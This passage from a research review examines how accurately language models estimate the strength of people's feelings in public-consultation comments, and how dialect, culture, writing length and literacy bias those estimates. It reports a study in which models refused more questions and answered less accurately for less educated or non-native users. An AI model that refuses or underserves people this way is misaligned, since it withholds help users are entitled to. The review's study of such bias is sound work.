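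When a comment doesn't say how the writer weighed one thing against another, a model can only guess from what similar writers tend to do. This is a serious limit on estimates of how much people care. One resident may write a page of complaints about the library's opening hours but barely mind if it closes, while another who depends on the library may write only a line praising the staff.

The scores were far more consistent than accurate. GPT-4.1's ratings under the two prompts were within one point of each other for 99.8% of fans. A council could still use scores like these to decide which comments an official reads first. The best set-up flagged 94% of the fans who had rated their experience from 0 to 4, though 43% of the fans it flagged had given a higher rating.

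### Direction comes through better than strength

A satisfaction rating combines how good or bad something was with how strongly the person felt about it. Emotion researchers measure the two separately, as valence and arousal, and in several recent studies people rated their own feelings on both.

Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 American adults an AI companion for two weeks. In each of 1,093 sessions, the participant described an event and rated their own valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control) from 1 to 9, before seeing any interpretation from the system. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the same ratings from the participant's words, a description of the user, an example event with the user's own ratings, and a running memory that included its earlier errors. A second paper, *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and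 colleagues, 2026), reports on the same people and sessions, so the two count as one study. The papers give slightly different correlations between the estimates and the self-ratings for valence (0.669 and 0.681) and the same one for arousal (0.236).

The SemEval competition for language-analysis systems set a similar task in 2026. It used essays and lists of feeling words written by American service-industry workers, who had rated their own valence and arousal. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came first overall, which used GPT-5.

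| Study and material | Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues, accounts of daily events | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Hryhoryeva and colleagues, essays and feeling words | GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| El-Tawil and colleagues, natural monologues | gpt-oss-20B | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| El-Tawil and colleagues, acted conversations | gpt-oss-20B | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The first two rows give ordinary correlations. The last two use a stricter coefficient, which also falls when the model's ratings differ from the speakers' in level or spread, so the fair comparison is between values in the same row. Valence has the highest value in each row.

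The 0.55 for arousal came largely from writers whose earlier ratings the model had seen, and GPT-5 scored only 0.36 in a development test. One writer shows why earlier ratings help. This person wrote lists such as "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful" and rated their own valence at 2 out of 4, the neutral midpoint. The model predicted 4 without the writer's earlier ratings, as most readers would, and 2 with them. The words alone could not have shown that the rating would be 2, whether the writer felt neutral or just used the scale oddly.

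Interviews with the companion's users fit the same pattern. Eight of the 19 described times when it identified the right feeling but misjudged its strength. "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad," one said. Another began softening her wording so that the system wouldn't exaggerate her feelings, and a third learned to spell out how strong their feelings were.

Quan and colleagues point out that the system transcribed speech before analysing it, which removed the tone of voice. That may have made its estimates less accurate, but the speech model tested by El-Tawil and colleagues had access to tone and still almost completely failed to predict the speakers' own ratings of activation. People don't always sound as agitated as they feel. In the acted conversations, where speakers rated themselves after watching the recordings, their activation ratings agreed with observers' at 0.56. People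 watching themselves on film may judge themselves as an observer would, so a consultation should probably collect ratings when people write their comments, not after they have reread them.

Participants rated the companion's understanding at 5.45 out of 7 on average, but these ratings had almost no correlation with the size of its errors on valence or arousal. They never saw its estimates and were judging the conversation. A platform that asks users "Did we understand you?" may therefore get positive answers even when its scores are wrong.

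Text scores and self-reports can also differ in group averages. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial of mindfulness training, people who used a specialised AI platform came to write more positively than people who used a general chatbot. The difference in self-reported mood was not statistically significant, although a pilot can easily miss a real difference.

El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B rate how personally significant each monologue was to its speaker. Agreement between the model's valence estimates and the speakers' own was 0.8 for the monologues it rated most significant, and near zero for those it rated least significant. If consultations work the same way, models will estimate the direction of feeling best for the people with the most at stake. But the speakers never rated significance themselves, so the result doesn't show that a model can identify those people.

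Emotional arousal differs from preference intensity, since someone may be furious about a parking ticket and forget it within days. The arousal results are a reason not to assume that a model that identifies stance well will estimate strength equally well. But they may understate how well models can estimate importance, because people often say what is at stake for them ("I have no computer") even when they don't describe their agitation.

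### The missing test of issue importance

A literature search up to December 2026 found no study that compared a model's estimate of how important an issue was to a writer with the writer's own rating. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist. The GPT-3.5 study by Simons and colleagues estimated importance but checked the scores against the stance of each tweet. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) used promising material, the answers Americans gave when a long-running election survey asked them to name the country's most important problem. But it had models judge how emotional the answers were, and it checked those judgments against coders' labels.

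Conference notes on the blog snurb.info describe a project in which the stances a language model inferred from open-ended answers correlated substantially with closed-ended answers from the same survey. Testing importance the same way would need little more than one extra survey question.

When people rate how much they care about several things, their ratings can bunch near the top of the scale. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) asked people to rate how important seven qualities of an AI system's responses were to them, and 33 of the 1,396 participants gave all seven the same rating. To deal with bunching, the study subtracted each person's average from their ratings and divided by the spread of those ratings, which leaves only what that person considers relatively important. The 33 had no spread to divide by, so they were left out of that part of the analysis. A consultation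 that asked about several issues could do the same, but the adjusted figures would no longer show whether one resident cares more than another overall.

### Reading a low correlation

Even a perfect model would not correlate perfectly with self-reports, because the reports contain noise. Psychologists have a standard formula for how much noise weakens a correlation, which goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904:

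observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the self-reports)

Suppose the true correlation between a model's scores and how much people care is 0.6, and the reliability is 0.9 for the scores and 0.7 for the self-reports. The observed correlation would then be about 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.7), or 0.48. An analyst who blamed the model for the whole gap between 0.48 and 1 would be too harsh, because with these reliabilities even a true correlation of 1 would show up as only about 0.79.

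The formula can also estimate a true correlation from an observed one. If the same reliabilities applied to the companion study, the observed arousal correlation of 0.236 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.30. For noise alone to reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to 0.236, the two reliabilities would have to multiply to about 0.15. If the score reliability were 0.9, the self-report reliability would have to be about 0.17, which would make the self-reports nearly worthless. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the weak result.

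To use the formula, an analyst needs real estimates of both reliabilities. Asking some residents to write and rate again is a better check than running the model twice on the same comment, which misses how differently a resident might have written a week later. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated. A resident in a bad mood might write a harsher comment and tick a higher number, which would raise the correlation.

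If text scores correlate weakly with self-reports in a decent sample, they can't replace people's own answers in that setting. At a correlation of 0.24, the scores account for about 6% of the variation in the self-reports. A low correlation doesn't show whether the scores or the self-reports are wrong. The model may have misread the text, the text may have left out what mattered, or people may have interpreted the rating scale differently. The correlation will also be low if nearly everyone cares about equally, because there is little variation to predict.

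Giving the same texts to other readers helps to separate these explanations. If a stronger model gets closer to the self-reports, the first model was missing something in the text. If careful human readers and several different models all match the self-reports about equally well, the limit is more likely to be the text, though they may all be missing the same thing. Adding information is more revealing, as when the SemEval writer's earlier ratings corrected a mistake that a closer reading of the lists would not have fixed.

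High correlations can also mislead, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged. The baseball predictions correlated with the fans' ratings at 0.82 but were about a point too low on average. A shift that affects only a minority of writers barely changes the correlation either. Suppose scores and self-reports correlate at 0.80, and the model then scores a random tenth of the writers a full standard deviation too low, enough to move someone from the middle of the ranking to roughly the bottom sixth. The overall correlation falls only to about 0.77. To find an error like that, the analyst has to calculate the signed error for each group separately.

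## Dialect and culture: when the same feeling gets a different score

Dialect is a likely source of such an error, because people who care equally may express their feelings in different grammar, vocabulary and tone. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues warned in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) that sentiment analysis might mischaracterise or miss the opinions of dialect speakers. They studied African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which has its own consistent grammar and is still the main test case. Not all African Americans speak it, and some of its speakers are not African American.

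Grammar alone can mislead a reader. In African American Vernacular English, "the bus be late" means that the bus is usually late. Someone who doesn't know the form may take it as a complaint about one morning and underestimate the problem.

Models can mistake strong language for anger. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) points out that "you're a fool" is often banter in African American communities, though white readers may hear an insult. "Get your lazy behind out of bed" may be a livelier way of saying "get out of bed". Models learn to recognise feelings from examples that people have labelled, and if those people don't speak the dialect, the models learn their misreadings.

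### Anger in Los Angeles tweets

Dorn and colleagues analysed 2.7 million tweets sent from the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014. Their software measured each tweet's dialect density, an average over features such as dropping "is" ("she a nurse"), particular slang words and two kinds of profanity. Dialect density correlated at 0.68 with the African American share of the local population.

Annotators then labelled 875 tweets, about half of them dialect-heavy, marking each of seven emotions as absent, slight or strong. For the dialect-heavy tweets, the team used only labels from three African American annotators who speak AAVE. For the others, it used labels from the whole pool of 12 annotators (or 11, according to the paper's introduction).

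SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, detected anger in 60% of the dialect-heavy tweets that annotators judged free of it, compared with 25% of such tweets with little or no dialect. Both rates are high partly because the researchers counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo gave it a score of 0.05 or more. GPT-4o mini made far fewer false detections of anger, but its rate was still 2.8 times as high for dialect-heavy tweets as for those with little or no dialect. It also missed joy four times as often in the dialect-heavy tweets. For Latimer, a version of GPT-4o mini tuned on more diverse texts, the anger ratio was only slightly lower, at 2.6.

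Dorn and colleagues ran regressions on the labels to find out which features mattered. The models' labels depended most on "ass" used as a pronoun or intensifier, as in "I divorced his ass". The n-word came next, followed by verbs without the standard -s ending. The same three features most influenced annotators who didn't speak AAVE. For the AAVE speakers, the most influential feature was "done" marking a completed action ("she done left already"), and profanity mattered less.

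The AAVE speakers marked more emotion than the other annotators did, except for disgust in dialect-heavy tweets. The models' excess anger predictions are therefore unlikely to arise because AAVE speakers are reluctant to label anger. Their labels also suggest that a model trained on outsiders' labels could miss some emotions as well as detect others that aren't there.

Across Los Angeles, the models predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with a larger African American population (a correlation of 0.27) and less in those with a larger white population (−0.51). For joy, the correlations were −0.10 for the African American population and 0.27 for the white population. These figures leave out GPT-4o mini and Latimer, which the team ran on only 2,500 tweets. Nobody labelled the full collection, so the correlations could reflect misreading, real differences in mood, or both. The false-positive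 rates suggest that misreading accounts for at least some of the pattern.

Three people are a small panel, and about a quarter of the dialect-heavy tweets had a label from only one of them. The tweets are also more than a decade old, and slang changes quickly. The two groups of tweets may have differed in subject as well as dialect. Most importantly for a consultation, the error rates concern whether an emotion was present, not how strong it was.

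### Strong concern or hostility

Falsely detected anger could help or hurt a resident whose comment goes through such a system. If the system treats anger as a sign of strong concern, it will overestimate how much the resident cares. If it filters out hostile comments or describes them to officials as abuse, the resident will count for less. If the system also misses joy, AAVE speakers who are delighted by a council's proposal for a youth centre may look lukewarm while those with mild doubts look furious, making the group appear more opposed than it is.

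Research on how models judge writers gives some idea of which outcome is more likely. It grew out of the matched-guise technique, which sociolinguists have used since about 1960. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' traits. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted this technique to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They gave models texts in AAVE or Standard American English and asked about the writers. The models of the time associated AAVE with more negative traits, and neither increasing model size nor training on human feedback solved the problem.

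Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with numerical ratings in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, using a scale from 1 to 5. Each pair had one tweet in AAVE and one in standard English. The models rated the AAVE versions as more aggressive, ruder and less articulate. The gap in articulateness was between 0.59 and 0.69 standard deviations of the paired differences, conventionally a medium-sized effect.

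Determination, the trait on the list closest to caring about an outcome, showed almost no dialect gap when the models rated each tweet alone. If consultations work the same way, AAVE speakers will seem more hostile without seeming more committed. It is far from certain that they do, because these were everyday tweets and nobody was using the ratings to make decisions.

The gaps generally grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect rose by about 52%, although some Llama models showed no consistent increase. This is a reason to be cautious about pairwise comparison, which otherwise works well for scoring text. Dialect may stand out less between real comments, because they also differ in content, but analysts who compare comments in pairs should test for dialect bias in pairs too.

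### Tests on newer models

A larger test, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), used 17,479 real AAVE tweets and six open-weight models, most of them from late 2024 or 2025. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into standard English and then back into AAVE. The six models labelled each version, including the original, as positive, negative or neutral.

The back-translation serves as a control, because a model would often label it differently from the original if the translator had changed the meaning. The main measure therefore uses only tweets where the two labels matched and AAVE speakers found the back-translation natural. Even among these tweets, Gemma 3 gave the standard version a different label in 13% of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 48%.

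Some of the 48% is probably noise. Llama gave all three versions of a tweet the same label in only 28% of the full set, and a model that unstable will sometimes produce matching labels by chance. The measure also doesn't show whether the changed labels became more negative. Gemma's 13% is more informative because its labels were much steadier.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that recent models, including GPT-5.5, still solved reasoning problems less accurately when the problems were in AAVE. The study didn't test how models judge emotional strength, but its result makes it unsafe to assume that newer models are free of dialect effects.

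Yang also used smaller open models to look for the cause. One possible cause was the way models split unfamiliar spellings into fragments. Forcing the models to process text one character at a time did not consistently narrow the accuracy gap, so at least part of the problem must lie in what they learned during training. The texts also seemed to have similar meanings. An embedding model gave AAVE tweets and their standard versions a similarity score of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. Analysts therefore can't assume that two comments with nearly identical embeddings will get the same intensity score.

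### Cultures and languages

People also learn different norms about how much feeling to show. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) drew on a survey in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. The Latin Americans were more expressive overall. An emphatic sentence is therefore weaker evidence of unusually strong feeling when the writer comes from a more expressive group, and a restrained sentence from someone in a less expressive group may understate how strongly they feel.

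A model could in principle allow for this, but only if it had learned the norms. When six models answered the same survey as members of each group, only Qwen 3 and Mistral 7B made the Latin Americans more expressive. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Phi-4 reversed the difference, and GPT-4o mini showed none. The team had questioned the Latin American personas in Spanish. When the questions were in English, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini got the direction right.

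The models in this experiment were playing characters and did not score anyone's writing. Still, the results suggest that telling a model a resident's background and asking it to adjust the score could make the score less accurate.

Language also makes a large difference. For *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), fluent speakers rated the strength of the emotions they perceived in short texts on a scale from 0 to 3. The table gives the correlations between these ratings and two models' estimates for five of the ten languages tested.

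| Language | DeepSeek-R1-70B, prompted | RemBERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Latin American Spanish | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| English | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Hausa | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Algerian Arabic | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The texts differ as well as the languages. The Algerian Arabic sentences came from a translated novel, for example, and the English ones from social media. But *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) also reports low scores for less-resourced languages in a competition that let teams combine and fine-tune several models. When detecting which emotions were present, the best team scored 0.82 out of 1 in English, 0.39 in Swahili and 0.33 in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique.

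Correlations don't show whether models score too high or too low, but there is some evidence that they underestimate emotional intensity in Ethiopian languages such as Amharic and Tigrinya. According to *Enhancing Multi-Label Emotion Analysis and Corresponding Intensities for Ethiopian Languages* (2025), models frequently returned "no emotion" and "no intensity". A consultation that scored comments this way would record many people who wrote in these languages as not caring at all.

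### How to run a paired-text test for dialect

A paired-text test shows whether dialect itself changes a score. It works best when it starts with real comments by dialect speakers, which people fluent in both varieties then rewrite in standard English. The 2,019 tweet pairs that Kondapally and colleagues used come from *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020), by Sophie Groenwold and colleagues. Groenwold's team hired people to rewrite the tweets and asked AAVE speakers to check that the meaning had not changed.

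For intensity scores, the checkers should also confirm that both versions express the same strength of feeling. "I'd hate to lose the library" and "I'd be sorry to lose the library" could pass as having the same meaning, but a good model should score them differently. The versions must also match in stance, reasons, personal stake and amount of detail, and as closely as possible in length, because length alone can affect scores.

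Swearing is harder to hold constant. The same word may be mild in one dialect and harsh in another, so copying it can change the strength of feeling expressed, but removing it leaves one of the main causes of error untested. The practical solution is to write some pairs without swearing and others in which fluent speakers choose an equivalent expression, and to report the two sets separately.

The analyst scores every text on its own, with the same prompt and settings, and subtracts the standard version's score from the dialect version's. The average difference is the gap. With *n* pairs whose differences have a standard deviation of *s*, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

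gap ± 1.96 × *s* ÷ √*n*

Suppose the dialect versions in 200 pairs score an average of 0.6 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.88, so the average gap is larger than chance would explain. Narrowing the margin of error to 0.25 points either way would take about 250 pairs.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which they aren't if 40 people each supplied five comments. In that case, the analyst should resample the writers many times, keeping each writer's comments together, and see how much the gap varies. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the system is fair. The council should decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate and check whether the interval excludes anything larger.

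Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average gap, so Kondapally and colleagues also average the absolute differences. That average is above zero for any model whose answers vary, even if dialect has no effect, so it needs a baseline, such as the average absolute difference between two versions of the same comment in the same dialect.

A model can write the dialect versions in minutes for very little money, but they may not match how speakers use the dialect. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) found that three models wrote AAVE quite differently from its speakers. "Ain't" appeared in about 85 of every 10,000 sentences in interviews with real speakers, compared with 254 in Gemma 2's imitations and less than one in GPT-4o mini's. The models' text was also more positive than the speakers' own, especially GPT-4o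 mini's, and the imitated interviews often relied on stereotypes about poverty and violence. Newer models may do better, but a council would have to check.

Rule-based conversion is also a poor substitute for real dialect because its output tends to stay too close to standard English. In Yang's comparison, the similarity between rule-made AAVE and its source text was above 0.98, compared with 0.92 between real tweets and their rewrites, though the two sets also differed in subject and style. A system may therefore treat rule-converted sentences fairly and still misread real speakers.

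If a model has to do some of the writing, it is better to give it real dialect and have it produce the standard version, as in the 17,479-tweet study. Back-translation can then catch some changes in content. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of image generators, used one model to convert standard prompts into dialect and a different one to convert them back, then compared the results with the originals for meaning and toxicity. However, only speakers of the dialect can confirm that the converted prompts sound like their own speech.

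People who speak different dialects may also write about different things, which paired texts don't capture, so Hofmann and colleagues tested unmatched texts as well. A paired test also can't show which of two scores is more accurate, so the analyst still needs self-reports from the people who wrote the original comments.

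## Length, literacy and silence: who is read as caring less

Suppose a night-shift nurse sends one line about her bus route, and her retired neighbour sends two pages. Even if they speak the same dialect, a system may underestimate how much the nurse cares, because her line contains fewer clues. If she finds written English difficult, poor spelling or a small vocabulary may lower her score further. If she falls asleep before writing anything, the system has nothing to base an estimate on.

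The length of what someone writes is partly evidence of how much they care, but it is hard to interpret. Two pages take effort, and people seldom make that effort over something they hardly care about. The effort is much smaller, though, for someone who has free time and has written reports throughout their career.

### What a short text leaves out

A careful reader who learns little from a comment should assume that its writer is close to average. Statisticians express this as:

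estimate = average + *r* × (reading − average)

The reading is how strongly the writer seems to care if the text is taken at face value. The value of *r* runs from 0 for an uninformative text to 1 for one that leaves no doubt. Suppose residents average 5 out of 10 for how strongly they care, and the nurse's line and the neighbour's letter both have a reading of 9. If *r* is 0.8 for the letter and 0.3 for the line, the estimate is 8.2 for the neighbour and 6.2 for the nurse.

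The 6.2 mostly reflects how little the nurse wrote. This reader doesn't always score short texts lower, since it would raise a one-line comment that read like a 1 to 3.8. But it underestimates people who care a great deal and write briefly, and if most of them work nights or struggle with writing, the result is a group bias. Language models don't apply this formula, but even a perfectly calibrated score would behave roughly this way.

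### Information and padding

Models used as judges often favour longer texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 *Guardian* science articles and four models judge the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%. Length affected the results, but some of the longer summaries may have been better, since 14 extra words can add a useful fact.

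In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) altered answers to separate the effect of length from that of quality. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so a fair judge would call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
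| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

In another 25 pairs, one answer was incomplete, and all five models chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So they all rewarded information, and three of them rewarded padding too. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the differences between them are a good reason to test whichever model a council uses.

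Four of the five models also strongly favoured answers with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. Two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average. A neighbour who knows how to lay out a report might benefit from the models' preference too.

A list of criteria may reduce the effect of length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six models graded answers against such a list. Longer answers to the same question scored higher because they met more of the criteria, and length and score typically correlated at between 0.60 and 0.74. Length itself did not appear to raise scores, since one family of answer sheets was more than twice as long as the other, yet their average scores were almost identical, at 0.868 and 0.875. A consultation prompt could similarly include the criterion that the writer describes a personal consequence,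 which "I can't get to work" meets in five words.

All three studies had models judge the quality of machine-written answers. Applying their results to estimates of how much a citizen cares is an inference, and studies of human writing have less consistent results.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested their company's system for scoring short answers on skills such as teamwork. The system combines GPT-5-series models with a regression trained on human ratings. They altered 545 answers by 318 students and scored them again:

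- Repeating the whole answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale.
- Adding a sentence that restated the scenario made the answers 77% longer and left the average almost unchanged.
- Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average to 3.28.

Padding did not help, but a memorised phrase helped slightly. In a consultation, "This matters enormously to me" could have the same effect, which would benefit people who know that it works.

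Models can give length less weight than people do when scoring school essays. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 American pupils' essays from 1 to 6. Length correlated at 0.73 with the human scores but at only 0.42 with the typical model's. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points above the human raters and the longest fifth 0.78 points below them. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a similar difference on essays from the same source, but on a second collection the model's scores followed length somewhat more closely than the human scores did. In *MMReview* (2025), models reviewing academic papers gave longer papers higher scores, which did not match how human reviewers scored them.

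The essay results also raise doubts about human labels. After calibration on 100 human-scored essays, word count alone predicted the remaining human scores better than any of the 18 models. Perhaps pupils with more to say wrote more, or perhaps raters favored longer essays for their length. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on readers' judgments of how much residents care could learn a real link between length and caring, or only the readers' bias toward length. Testing the model against the same readers wouldn't distinguish the two.

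A council that has collected self-reports can look for length bias by fitting this equation to its data:

score = *a* + *b* × self-report + *c* × log(number of words)

If *c* is positive, residents who wrote more got higher scores than residents who reported caring equally but wrote less. This suggests bias but doesn't prove it, because self-reports are noisy and length may reflect real concern that they missed. A paired-text test like the one for dialect helps to settle the question. The analyst pads some comments with sentences that merely restate the proposal, which leaves the writer's concern fixed, and checks whether the scores change.

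### Spelling, vocabulary and schooling

Spelling probably matters less than vocabulary and organisation. In Walsh and Ivan's tests, random typing errors had little effect until more than about 30% of characters were wrong, by which point a human reader could barely follow the text.

Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to a real consultation, *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*. Eight models summarised, under varying conditions, 182 public comments on two US environmental rule changes, producing more than 106,000 summaries. Adding spelling and grammar mistakes to the less well-written comments made almost no difference. But summaries were less close to the original when the comment had weaker content, organisation or vocabulary.

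The mistakes were mild, at 2 to 2.5 per 100 words, about half the rate earlier research found among native speakers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who really struggle to write. The effect of weaker writing may also be partly fair, because a vague comment is hard for anyone to summarise.

The measure of closeness is a bigger worry because it comes from all-mpnet-base, an embedding model that nearly always failed Blair and colleagues' test with reversed opinions. A summary that kept a writer's vocabulary but reversed their stance could therefore count as faithful.

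Kim and colleagues also varied how writers introduced themselves. When a comment began with "I am a street vendor" instead of "I am a financial analyst", the summary was about 1% less similar to the original, and its language was 0.7 of a school grade simpler. Race and gender had no consistent effect. A 1% difference hardly matters for a single comment, but this bias affects a whole group. It seemed larger for poorly written comments, though that result was exploratory.

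These findings fit the argument in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) that summarising models may misread or overlook informal comments from marginalised groups because the models learn mainly from formal writing, such as news articles and government reports.

Essay scoring offers larger samples of second-language writing. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) ran a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test, written by speakers of 11 languages. Human examiners had sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands. Within the same band, the model scored speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean between 0.21 and 0.33 points lower, on a five-point scale, than speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish. It rated 51% of the European group's low-band essays as medium, but only 34% of the East Asian group's.

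Gayed gives two possible explanations, and both may be true. The model may react to habits of phrasing and organisation that the examiners didn't count, or the European writers may really have been nearer the top of each band. The second explanation is plausible because 61% of the German speakers' essays were in the high band, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers'.

A model may also infer a writer's background. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested GPT-4o on essays from a collection of more than 25,000. The model could to some extent identify whether a student was a native English speaker, and its scoring error for non-native speakers was larger when it correctly identified them as non-native.

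Intensity scores, unlike essay scores, are not supposed to depend on the quality of the writer's English. But a resident with limited English may use "bad" for everything from a nuisance to a catastrophe. The text is then as much of a problem as the model, since even a fair reader would need to ask what the resident meant.

### People who write nothing

Some people appear silent only because software doesn't read everything they submit. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, collected 786,197 comments sent to the US Environmental Protection Agency between 2010 and 2022, and 56.8% of them consisted only of an attachment. Software that read just the text box would treat more than half of the comments as empty. Many of these came from organisations, so this mistake doesn't always hurt the weakest.

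The number of comments is also a poor guide to how many people took part or how much each of them cared. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies over ten years. The Federal Communications Commission received 30.6 million of them, including about 25 million in one 2017 proceeding on internet regulation. Many of those 25 million came from mass campaigns that supplied the text.

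Kim and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. They retrieved 9,438 comments and removed 6,923 as near-duplicates. Someone who signs a campaign letter may care enormously or may have clicked a link between two other tasks. The text is the same in both cases, so an intensity score describes the letter's author rather than the signer.

Taking part also requires knowing that a proposal exists and what it would change. Fan and Yao argue that inequality arises mainly at this stage, because organisations and individuals differ in how well they can find and contest the provisions that affect them. They infer this from who commented on which rules and did not measure this ability directly. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, analysed more than 52,000 comments on five energy and climate rules. It also warns that the process fails to engage many people with a stake,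 particularly in marginalised communities.

None of these studies asked people who stayed silent how much they cared. Under the definition used by Cavaillé and colleagues, stronger preferences make people more likely to act, so silence is some evidence of caring less. How strong that evidence is depends on how hard it is to act. Suppose two groups of 1,000 residents care equally about a bus route, but one has free evenings and the other works nights. Suppose also that the system correctly scores everyone who writes.

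| | Free evenings | Night shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Care strongly (9 out of 10) | 200 | 200 |
| Care mildly (3 out of 10) | 800 | 800 |
| Strong carers who write | 120 | 30 |
| Mild carers who write | 160 | 16 |
| Average score of those who write | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Total of their scores | 1,560 | 318 |

The true average is 4.2 for both the night workers and the residents with free evenings. Adding the scores gives the residents with free evenings almost five times as much weight as the night workers. Averaging the scores makes the night workers look more concerned and overstates concern in both groups. If the council counts silence as zero, it ignores 170 of the 200 night workers who care strongly.

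The silent night workers are also more likely to care strongly than the silent residents who have free evenings (about 18% compared with 11%). A council could correct for this if it knew the participation rates, but it can only learn those by asking some of the people who didn't write.

Models are not a ready substitute for people who don't comment, and they also make errors when predicting absent people's votes. When Spangher and colleagues asked models how proposed rules should change, only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched what real commenters had said. Most of the models agreed least with labour unions. The models also seldom argued from personal experience, as human commenters did, though such arguments are often the best sign of what is at stake.

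### Fixed lengths, follow-up questions and speech

Fixing the length of summaries worked for Zarei and colleagues because they could send each one back to its model up to 100 times. Depending on the model, only 7% to 60% of first drafts came within 10% of the target length. Residents wouldn't tolerate being asked to rewrite their comments that often. A word limit would restrict the neighbour without helping the nurse, and a minimum length would exclude her. Kim and colleagues dropped 498 comments because they were under 50 words. That is reasonable in an experiment on summaries, but in a consultation it would exclude the people whose scores most need checking.

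A better approach would be to ask everyone the same short questions, each with a small answer box: what would change for you, how often, and what would you do instead? The answers would supply the missing information. If they raised *r* from 0.3 to 0.6 in the earlier formula, the nurse's estimate would rise from 6.2 to 7.4.

Follow-up questions from a chatbot could do the same, but a chatbot that improvises may serve some people worse than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered questions about common misconceptions less accurately when the biography described a less educated person or a non-native speaker. Claude Opus also refused almost 11% of questions for less educated non-native speakers, compared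 with 3.6% when there was no biography.

Those models are old, but Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found a related effect across 34 open-weight models in *Lost in Translation*. They had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency. Each one-step improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised reply quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. These effects are modest, but a tenfold increase in model size raised quality by only about 0.21 points. Using fixed wording for follow-up questions avoids part of this problem, and the most useful question asks people directly how strongly they care.

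Letting people speak instead of type would help those who find typing hard or have only a few minutes. It removes spelling mistakes, which seem to be the smaller problem, but leaves differences in vocabulary and organisation, and transcription software can make errors with unfamiliar accents. Tone of voice doesn't reliably make up for these problems, since the estimates from the speech model that El-Tawil and colleagues tested barely tracked how activated the speakers said they felt. The best reason to offer speech is that more people might take part, and a council could test this with a small trial.

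### Rewriting everyone into the same style

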